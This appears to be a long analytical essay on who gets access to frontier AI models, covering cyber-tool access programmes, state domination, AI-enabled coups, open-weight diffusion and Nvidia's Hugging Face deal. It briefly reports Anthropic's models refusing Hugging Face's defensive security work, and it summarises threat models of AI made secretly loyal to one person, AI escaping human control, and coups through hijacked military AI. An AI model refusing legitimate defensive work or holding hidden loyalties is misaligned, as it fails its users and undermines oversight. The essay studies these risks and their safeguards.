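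Anthropic says that checking flaws, reporting them and getting fixes installed now takes longer than finding them. This weakens the case for letting thousands of organisations scan the same public code at once, because the volunteers who maintain it could get more reports than they can handle. It also makes the head start shorter than it looks, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed.

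Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight back when OpenAI's models attacked it, but Anthropic's models refused because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face said this forced it to turn to an open-source Chinese model. OpenAI has conceded that the limits on Astra will also stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those limits are still easier to justify than an open release, given what attackers could do with one.

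### Two banks

Suppose two banks compete for the same customers, and a developer gives only one of them a model that finds software flaws. Both banks run Linux and the same web browsers, so if the chosen bank finds a flaw there and reports it, the fix reaches its rival as well. But each bank has also written millions of lines of its own code, and when the chosen bank fixes flaws in its code, its rival doesn't benefit. The chosen bank can then tell customers, perhaps correctly, that their money is safer there. Criminals who find that bank harder to break into may turn to its rival, whose customers had no say in who got the model.

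How much the other bank loses depends on how long it has to wait. Say that attackers will have a similar tool W months after the chosen bank gets the model, that the second bank waits d months for access, and that it then needs r months to find and repair its flaws. It will face attackers with the new tool while some of those flaws are still open for

d + r − W months,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Counted from April, that gives a W of 8 to 14 months. If repairs take four months and the second bank has to wait until applications open in October, d is 6, and it finishes in month 10. With a W of 8 it spends two months exposed. With a W of 14 it finishes four months early, and the wait has done it no such harm.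 Nobody knows W in advance, so a cautious developer would plan for the low end and let the second bank in within four months.

JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named in April, though other banks may have been among the 40 or so organisations it did not name. A bank that Anthropic left out could still scan its code with older models. From August it could also run Mythos 5 through Claude Security if it had an enterprise plan, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. That wait was a little over four months, close to the limit in the example.

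Anthropic could argue that the bank with more customers should go first because a break-in there would hurt more people. That is reasonable on security grounds, but it also means that the bigger competitor always gets the better tool. Anthropic would also have good reason to keep the smaller bank out if criminals could reach the model through that bank's poorly guarded access, or if Anthropic could not support another partner. Neither reason justifies making a well-run bank wait once Anthropic has room for it. The worry about swamping volunteers does not apply to a bank that scans its own private code.

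It's harder to say whether the second bank has been wronged. A company can normally choose its customers, and the bank has no more right to Mythos than to a rival's trade secrets. But the developer says it holds the model back to protect the public, and a company that decides who gets protection for that reason is doing work people usually expect of a public authority. It seems fair to ask it to treat equally safe applicants alike. The strongest objection is that a developer that has to justify every refusal may decide to let nobody in, and then neither bank can repair anything. The rule therefore has to be easy for developers to follow.

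### What would make the choice fair

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest step, and Anthropic has largely taken it. A penetration-testing firm (one that breaks into clients' systems at their request) can see which memberships, certificates or reports would support its application for Red Team Access, though meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. The details still favour established firms. A small testing company without the usual credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, which excludes new companies as well as fake ones. Companies chosen early also keep an advantage. Anthropic said that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, whereas a newcomer must show that it is authorised to test systemically important infrastructure and what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

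A developer can set a time limit on answering applications or on how long selected users have exclusive access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has delayed the Red Team answers, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. These targets don't limit how long selected users can stay ahead. A developer could promise that, within a fixed number of months after the first partners get access, it will admit any applicant who meets the criteria or explain in writing why not. That promise would matter more to the two banks than a quick refusal.

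Anyone whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic, not an independent reviewer, also decides the second application. Anthropic limits its own discretion more in its programme for service firms that work with its models, where less is at stake. It moves a firm to a lower tier only at a yearly review, after 90 days' notice and a chance to put things right, with narrow exceptions. Ninety days' notice would be far too long if a firm were using Mythos to rob people, but Anthropic could cut off a suspect at once and have someone outside the company review the decision within days.

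Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to banks' anti-money-laundering checks on customers. Banks make those checks under public rules and a regulator's supervision, while AI developers wrote their own access rules. Even regulated banks sometimes close accounts without telling customers why, so copying their system would not guarantee users an explanation or an appeal.

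A public body could instead decide who gets a model. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be the right home for large security projects like Glasswing, though it did not propose that this body decide who gets a model. The closest existing arrangement is the joint reviews for Specialized Access, which leave the choice to one company and one government. A public body could publish its reasons and let a court review them, which would restrain a developer that favoured its friends. It would restrain a government less, as the June order showed, because courts are usually most reluctant to intervene in matters of national security. A Korean or French bank would also have to make its case in Washington unless other countries had seats on the body. The United States has little reason to offer those seats while its own companies have the best models.

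## Whether a lead could become control over a country or over other countries

Whoever decides which companies and countries get the best models already has some power over the rest. Some researchers think that a much larger lead in AI could let a state dominate every other state, or let a few people take over the state they live in. These are separate claims, because a small group could seize a country that is no stronger than its neighbours, and a country could dominate its neighbours while its own courts and elections kept working. The main obstacle for a state is other countries' nuclear weapons, while a small group needs the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse.

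### One state over all the others

The usual term for such a lead is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the rivals of the time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the winner has to be safe from later attacks. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It could have destroyed Soviet cities, but that did not give it control of the Soviet Union, which soon built its own bomb.

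*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views into three groups. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, which lets the leader pull away from everyone else. They expect the leader to then use its AI to design and mass-produce new weapons, and to disable its rivals quickly and easily, or threaten to, and make them shut down their own AI programmes so that nobody can catch up again. People who hold the extinction doctrine accept much of this but expect the AI to escape human control, so that no state wins. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do but never produces a weapon that lets one state prevail over all others. The paper classifies these views but doesn't test them.

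### What domination would require

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents with, for example, advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, but a nuclear-armed opponent could still retaliate. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, and only this level amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over everyone. However, only nine states have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance might be enough to control many of the others, apart from those that a nuclear power protects. It is easier to believe that a lead in AI could bring this more limited control, because it requires much less of the technology.

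No state yet has weapons that could turn a lead in AI into control over a country or over other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology, because Cortés also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

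To end nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's warheads before launch or shoot down nearly all of those the rival launches. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that reveal submarines at sea, AI that locates mobile launchers on land, and a missile shield. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

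Suppose the rival has N warheads and the attacker stops each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is

p^N.

If an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, it has about a 37% chance of stopping them all, and so a 63% risk that at least one arrives. Even if it could stop 999 in every 1,000, the risk would be almost 10%. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the case for racing to superintelligence, say that the United States is not willing to risk losing one major city in a war with China. If so, both risks would be too high. This calculation holds only if each warhead is stopped independently of the others. A cyberattack might stop them all at once by disabling the system that passes on the order to launch, and so might protect the attacker better than interceptors could.

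The leader would also need enough time. Say that it needs B months to turn a breakthrough in AI into working weapons and U months to disarm its rivals with them. The rivals are L months behind on the same path, and they need S months to notice the danger and disrupt the project. The leader's weapons are ready in month B and the rivals' in month L + B, so the leader has L months in which to use them. It succeeds only if

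U < L and B < S.

Suppose L is 6 months, U is 3, B is 24 and S is 12. The lead is long enough, but the rivals disrupt the project a year before the weapons are ready. If AI sped up engineering so much that B fell to 9, the leader would win with the same six-month lead. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the leader can design, test and build hardware, and factories and sea trials may be harder to speed up than research on a computer. The rivals could also respond without matching the weapons, by building more warheads or spreading them out more widely.

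Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one of them a monopoly, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that the fear of this would stop anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American race to superintelligence would risk the same kind of attack. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know it. If so, China and Russia have good reason to attack before the United States finishes. They would hold back only if they did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the argument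 for racing, a project of that size is unlikely to stay secret, and if rivals could win the race, the United States could lose it.

Rivals may still hesitate. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a sign of how far states might go. But it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government may be even less willing to risk war over a computer program whose abilities nobody can predict. It would also have to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out clearly from civilian AI, but this is doubtful while the leading companies use the same general-purpose models to serve customers and to speed up their own research. To stay stable, deterrence would need the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, which are for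 states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see into them.

All of these conditions depend on how fast AI improves. If one project leapt ahead within weeks, its rivals would have little time to protect their submarines or attack its data centres. If AI improves gradually and spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can probably keep up, as Katzke and Futerman point out. No project appears to have made such a leap so far, since the leading companies are only weeks or months apart in public tests. The forecast that one state could dominate the world therefore depends on a second forecast, that AI will greatly speed up its own development.

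A state that won might not keep its form of government. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. Amadori and colleagues mention "snap coups", in which whoever controls such a system overthrows the existing government.

### Taking over a state from inside

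Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, in 2025. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that established democracies are at risk too. The AI they have in mind would outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots that replace soldiers. They say such AI is far beyond today's systems.

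Their argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson describes a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it had to hand power back. Coups rarely get that far in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so anyone who joined a plot would expect to be arrested.

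Past coups also seem to be evidence against this premise. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, so plotters evidently don't need most of the army. Davidson takes his explanation from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make everyone believe the coup has already succeeded. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on nobody daring to contradict them. A tenth of the army can win if the rest do nothing. A weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that a few people have to act, most have to stand aside, and many have to go back to work afterwards. Of the four premises, this one has the most evidence behind it.

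### Replacing the people who might refuse

The next premise is that AI could do those people's work. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. For physical work, it cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

Replacing only some of the people could matter a great deal. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of n people, and each refuses with probability q, independently of the others. It goes through with probability

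(1 − q)^n.

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, an order that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of being carried out. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. People don't decide independently, as Singh's account makes clear, and one brave refusal can encourage others. Removing the person who would have refused first can therefore do more harm than this calculation suggests.

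Armies are harder to automate than offices. No robot today can replace an infantryman in general, and even an army of robots would need fuel, ammunition and repairs from people in factories and supply depots, who could stop work. Forethought accepts that the technology does not exist yet, but argues that military competition will push governments to adopt it, and that a plotter would need to control only part of the force. A head of state who replaced officials with obedient AI could prosecute opponents selectively, watch many more people, and avoid the civil servants who now delay bad orders or report them to the press. AI already does some office work, but no government has replaced its staff with it on anything like this scale, so replacing either soldiers or officials with AI is still a forecast.

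### Whose orders the machines would follow

AI that replaced soldiers or officials would pose this danger only if it obeyed the plotters. Forethought thinks a government might openly build such systems to obey one leader. Davidson says programming military robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law, since the president is commander in chief.

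A leader who demanded a personally loyal army would reveal the plan. A legislature, a court or the press could object, and many officers would. Forethought replies that nobody has to make the demand so openly. Under pressure from a foreign threat, a government might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. The conflict would come to light only in a constitutional crisis, when the two sides disagree about what the law is. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If governments removed the operators and changed nothing else, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. This is a gap in present practice, but any claim that governments would leave it open once the weapons existed is a guess about politics.

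Forethought also worries that someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person, so that they appeared to serve the army or the government until that person called on them. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), today's models lack the abilities a sophisticated hidden loyalty would need, but methods for finding one remain badly underdeveloped.

### Abilities that only a few people have

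The last premise is that a few people could have much stronger AI than anyone else. Forethought says that if everyone had equally capable systems, different groups could keep one another in check. Unlike the premises about replacing people and securing loyalty, this one is already true to a small degree, because developers reserve their strongest hacking tools for selected users.

But there are several such developers, and their leads over one another are short. If the head of one company tried to use its AI against the state, the government could turn to that company's competitors for help. Forethought replies that the number of leading developers may shrink as training costs rise, with the largest training run likely to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for national security, and the first company to automate AI research might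 get far ahead of the others.

Forethought also points out that power can concentrate inside a company. Today many employees can use the latest models because they need them for their work. If AI did the research, senior executives might need few colleagues and could keep the strongest models to themselves. Outsiders might not know what those models could do.

Competition between AI companies protects a country better against a company's leaders than against its own government, because a head of state might get access to every company's models at once. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can change who may use a company's AI, but it did not show that officials could take the models for themselves.

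### Routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could order military robots to carry it out, if their command structure allowed that. A person to whom the robots were secretly loyal could also order it. Someone with a large enough lead in hacking could take over the army's robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that cyberattacks are especially attractive because they can give the attacker control of the weapons as well as disabling them for the defender. Finally, someone could build a new force in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that has automated its factories, and the company's chief executive has its robots make thousands of tiny drones that neutralise key officials.

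The secret army is the least convincing of the four. Its builder would have to buy large amounts of materials, power and land, and somebody outside the company would notice. Forethought replies that the factories could be legal and visible until the last moment if they made general-purpose robots that the company could quickly turn into weapons. This assumes that no government watches such factories or insists on a veto over them, and that the company is already a very large manufacturer. Hacking needs less preparation, but an attacker would have to break into many systems at once. That is much easier if a single developer's AI has designed most of them and they share the same flaws.

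A leader could also undermine a democracy without any military AI. Davidson considers mature democracies robust against military coups but less so against executive coups, in which an elected head of state removes the checks on his own power one at a time. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Such a leader could use better AI than the opposition's to plan election campaigns, find loopholes in the constitution and spread disinformation. Leaders have done all of this without AI, so this route needs the fewest new inventions, and it would be hard to tell how much difference AI had made.

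### What might prevent it

Among other safeguards, Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that no individual command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy their AI from several independent developers, so that a flaw or hidden loyalty in one developer's systems would not affect all of their AI. More tentatively, it suggests that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that each should have an off-switch that works independently of the AI.

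The rule about obeying the law would do little against an executive coup, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first. It also leaves the AI to decide what is legal when a president and a court disagree. Forethought says it doesn't know how AI should handle such cases. The rule that several people must control the weapons avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on the AI judging the law correctly.

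Other safeguards would make the rules harder to break. Independent groups would test whether a model can be persuaded to help with a coup, auditors would examine the model and its training data, and security measures would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Forethought also wants more people, including employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties, to have access to the strongest models and know what they can do. It opposes merging the leading developers into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers.

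Wider access makes it easier for terrorists or hostile states to get dangerous tools. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous abilities with several independent bodies, but not with the public. For hacking, it proposes giving access first to those who secure critical systems, under the supervision of more than one party. Developers' current access programmes follow the advice on who gets access first, but they do little to restrain the developers themselves.

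A leader determined to seize power might first remove all these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second argument is stronger. A contract protects the public only while the government needs the supplier and respects the contract, but a rule that three officers must approve an order forces a would-be dictator to recruit accomplices, who may reveal the plan.

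### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (April 2025, updated December 2025) describes how a few people could end up in charge without breaking any law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. People are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

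One way a lead in AI could become control over a country is through taxes. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people work better and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, a government might serve the companies. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to become less accountable to their citizens. The resource curse is evidence for this risk, but not every oil-rich country suffers from it. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy.

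A company or country might also outgrow the rest of the world, though Hadshar calls this route speculative. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, according to Hadshar, and no company earns as much as 1%. A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as everyone else combined. To reach 99%, it would have to produce 99 times as much as everyone else, and that ratio would have to double a little over eight times to get there. A company starting at 1% would need more than thirteen doublings. If the ratio doubled every year, the country would need a monopoly on advanced AI for more than eight years and the company for more than thirteen. Other countries could use that time to copy the technology, tax the winner or refuse to trade with it. Much faster growth would shorten those times, so this route also depends on AI speeding up its own development.

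Hadshar also worries that people could lose the ability to see what is happening. Companies and governments may keep their most advanced work secret, events may move too fast for ordinary people to follow, and the AI advisers people rely on may favour the companies that made them. Wealthy groups could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually. Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the problem and doubts that it would be enough on its own to concentrate power. People can also check one company's model against another's, or against an open-weight model, as long as real competition lasts.

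*Governing Transformative AI's Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls a concentration of power "extreme" only if it severely and lastingly disempowers most people in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish that this will happen. Someone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. On the second question, Hadshar argues that elections may come too rarely to keep up, that misinformation may distort them, and that strikes lose their force once machines do the work. The point about strikes is the most persuasive if AI replaces most workers, but that is again a forecast. Until it happens, voters who notice the trend can vote to have the companies taxed or broken up, and they have strong reasons to do so.

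Hadshar concedes that concentrated power could reduce some other dangers. A single developer would have no competitors pushing it to cut corners on safety, and if only one actor had the means to make biological weapons, fewer people could misuse them. But she argues that the struggle to become that single actor could make everyone more reckless. Attempts to prevent concentration can also backfire. For example, stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for the officials who oversee them.

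## Spreading the technology quickly

People who favour rapid diffusion, or getting a technology into wide use quickly, hope to restrain company executives without giving officials more power. If thousands of companies, agencies and private citizens have nearly the same AI, everyone depends less on the good behaviour of whoever is ahead. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

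### What can spread

A small hospital that wants AI to help its doctors read X-rays could download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and retrain it on patients' images without those images leaving the building. No one could take the model away afterwards, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026. But the hospital would need suitable servers and someone who knows how to run them.

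It could instead pay a developer for access over the internet. That takes less work and usually brings a better model, but the developer can change or withdraw it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that after OpenAI changed the interfaces for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications that relied on them faced costly migrations.

Lower prices would let the hospital check every image instead of only the difficult ones. More computing power would let it retrain the model or run a larger one, and better-trained staff would notice the model's mistakes more often. A finished product, already connected to the hospital's records, would probably reach patients soonest, but the seller would then choose the model and the terms. These things spread at very different speeds, since a file of weights can be copied worldwide in hours, while a hospital may need years to change how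 its staff work.

### The same model in unequal hands

Suppose two companies download the same open-weight model to search for a new battery material. One can run 10 copies at once and the other 10,000. If the search takes 100,000 hours of the model's time, it lasts ten hours at the large company and nearly fourteen months at the small one. If each company must then test its best candidate in a laboratory for six months, the large company finishes in a little over six months and the small one in about twenty, so a thousandfold advantage in compute becomes a roughly threefold advantage in time. Compute matters most when the copies can work in parallel and no slower step follows, as in searching software for flaws.

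Data can matter more than the model or the compute. The ticket platform that doubled a grieving woman's fare knew her situation from her searches and messages, and a rival with the same model but without those records would have had no reason to raise its price. A large customer base also helps a company learn. A platform with 50 million customers can test a new pricing rule on 1% of them and soon know how 500,000 people react, which a shop with 300 customers can't do.

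Companies that download a model often rent the servers to run it. A company that switches from a closed model to an open one may therefore depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of the developer. It is still better off, because it can move the same weights to another cloud.

### Whether diffusion prevents abuse

The case for spreading the technology as a protection is that when many parties have a capability, fewer people have to deal with somebody who has it while they don't. Anyone who abuses it then gains less, since the victims can go elsewhere or retaliate with the same capability, and more people are equipped to notice and resist the abuse.

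Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the release cannot be reversed. But the largest open-weight models need data-centre servers, so fewer people can run them than can download them. Open-weight models also come from a few companies, the leading ones mostly Chinese, and any of them could decide not to publish its next model. People could still use the old models, but these would fall further behind every month.

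Having the model doesn't help people whose disadvantage has another cause. The man whose phone records a government agency bought would be no safer if he had the agency's software. Cheap AI could even make matters worse for people like him, because it lets small police forces and chains of shops analyse everyone's movements, which they could not afford to do before. Spreading the technology helps much more when the victim's problem is a lack of AI, as it was for the bank that had to wait for a model to scan its own code.

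Competition from open models does limit what a developer can get away with. Say that a customer could run an open model for a cost of p a year, that the closed model is worth g more to it than the open one, and that switching would cost s. The most the closed developer can charge for the year before the customer does better by leaving is

p + g + s.

If p is $20,000, g is $30,000 and s is $50,000, the developer can charge up to $100,000. A better open model that cuts g to $10,000 lowers the limit to $80,000, but s stays at $50,000 until someone makes switching easier. The same limit applies if the developer worsens its terms instead of raising its price.

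Switching costs may be large. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models capture about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Closed models therefore earn about six times as much per unit of use. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, but customers may also think closed models are worth the money, or may not want to run servers. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. Open releases narrow the quality gap, while rules on moving data and software between suppliers make switching easier.

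This limit protects only customers. A president who uses AI against his opponents has no customers to lose, and similar AI helps his opponents only if courts, newspapers and elections still give them a way to use it.

Spreading the technology also helps with detection, but less than its supporters suggest. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, and a consumer group could use cheap AI to send thousands of simulated shoppers to a ticket platform. But the simulated shoppers would lack the grieving woman's messages, so the platform would quote them the ordinary fare. To find out what it charged her, someone would need to see the platform's records, and the law would have to give them access.

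### Who uses AI and what it costs

Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or similar output) in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share it found. Singapore followed at 63.4%, then Norway, Ireland and France at 48% to 49%. The United States and China, which build nearly all of the frontier models, were not in the top five.

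Richer countries use AI more. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* puts usage at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, up from 22.9% and 13.1% in the first half of 2025, according to an earlier Microsoft report. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, from about 1.75 to 1.79, because usage grew at a similar rate in both groups. For poorer countries to catch up, their usage will have to grow considerably faster than that of richer countries.

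These estimates come from data that Microsoft collects through its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Microsoft also has an interest in selling AI. The estimates count a student who asked one question the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, so the gap in what people get out of AI could be much wider than the gap in use.

Large companies are also more likely than small ones to use AI. In a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 55% of large companies used AI, compared with about 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees.

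AI abilities that are no longer new are quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Anthropic cut the price of Mythos between April and October 2026 at a rate that would amount to roughly a tenfold fall over a year. These price drops can overstate the savings, because newer models often use far more tokens on each task. The newest abilities also remain expensive or unavailable for anyone who can't wait.

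### Invention and adoption in earlier industrial revolutions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption of technology mattered more than invention in past shifts in national power. He examines which country most widely spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that many industries can use. The usual account instead attributes a country's rise to its dominance of the newest and fastest-growing industries.

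Germany led the new chemical industry in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, for which the country had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers. He also describes how British mechanics who could build and maintain machinery spread it across many trades during the first industrial revolution.

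Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States, for example, also had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron. But the cases make it harder to believe that the country with the best model will automatically become the most powerful, and they suggest that training many competent users is worth more than training a few brilliant researchers.

Ding's theory applies less well to a state that uses a short lead to build a decisive weapon, because the spread he describes took decades. Unlike past technologies, AI might also speed up its own development. And Ding is writing about the power of nations, but a country whose companies and ministries all adopt AI may become richer and stronger without its citizens gaining any protection against their government.

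### What governments are doing

China's policy is the closest to Ding's advice. In August 2025, the State Council set targets under its "AI Plus" initiative for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It may well spread the economic benefits of AI faster than the market would. But it also aims to put AI into the work of a state that already watches its citizens closely, so it could increase the government's power over them even as it narrows the gap between companies.

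Public computing programmes try to spread computing power, the scarcest input to AI. The United States has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers computing time from agencies and companies, and the European Union is setting up "AI factories" around its supercomputers. India rents out about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised rate of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. By comparison, xAI had about 200,000 chips in a single data centre by early 2025. Programmes of this size can let universities test and adapt models, which makes abuse easier to detect, but they won't produce rivals to the leading companies.

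American policy has mostly favoured open models. In July 2025 the White House published a plan that encouraged them, and President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets the government get access to certain models for review up to 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review framework leaves out American open-weight models. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, companies submit them voluntarily, and open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August list of 15 technologies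 critical to national security did not include open-weight AI.

The government has been much less willing to let the newest abilities spread. In July it began to dictate which companies could use the latest frontier models, two people told CNBC, whose report ChinaTechNews carried as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. In November the government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

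The best open-weight models that American companies can download are Chinese, which puts Washington in an awkward position. When a ban seemed possible in July, several AI leaders spoke out against it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI did not oppose it outright, but told journalists that having more models is a good thing, Fortune (2026) reports. The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training data, and no premature restrictions on open models. They argued that competition keeps the gains of AI from ending up in a few hands. Microsoft organised the letter, OpenAI signed it later, and it had 235 signatories by August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

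Many of the signatories would profit from what they asked for. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and Microsoft rents out servers, so a good free model increases demand for what they sell. This explains why the letter discusses models more than the concentration of chips and cloud services, though it doesn't make the argument about competition wrong.

By mid-November the government had not restricted Chinese models. It was considering whether to make American companies publicly disclose that they use them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved providers based in the United States. That arrangement keeps the data in the United States, but it does not address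 the worry that companies will come to depend on Chinese developers for the next version. If companies gave up Chinese models, they would have to use American open-weight models, which lag nearly twice as far behind the frontier as Chinese ones. The American developers of closed models could then raise prices more easily.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most developers find open models through Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, which Fortune calculated was about 86 times its yearly revenue of roughly $150 million. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to choose, adapt and run AI.

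Owning Hugging Face would let Nvidia steer users toward its own chips without requiring them. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and every kind of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Even so, the site could suggest Nvidia's chips first or make models run well on them earlier than on others, and many users would accept the default. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) names such steering as the thing to watch. Nvidia is also the site's largest contributor of open models, so it would be competing with other suppliers on a site it owned.

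The power this would give Nvidia has limits. Anyone can copy model weights to another site, and Alibaba already runs a similar one, ModelScope. It would be harder to change users' habits and the many programs that fetch models from Hugging Face automatically.

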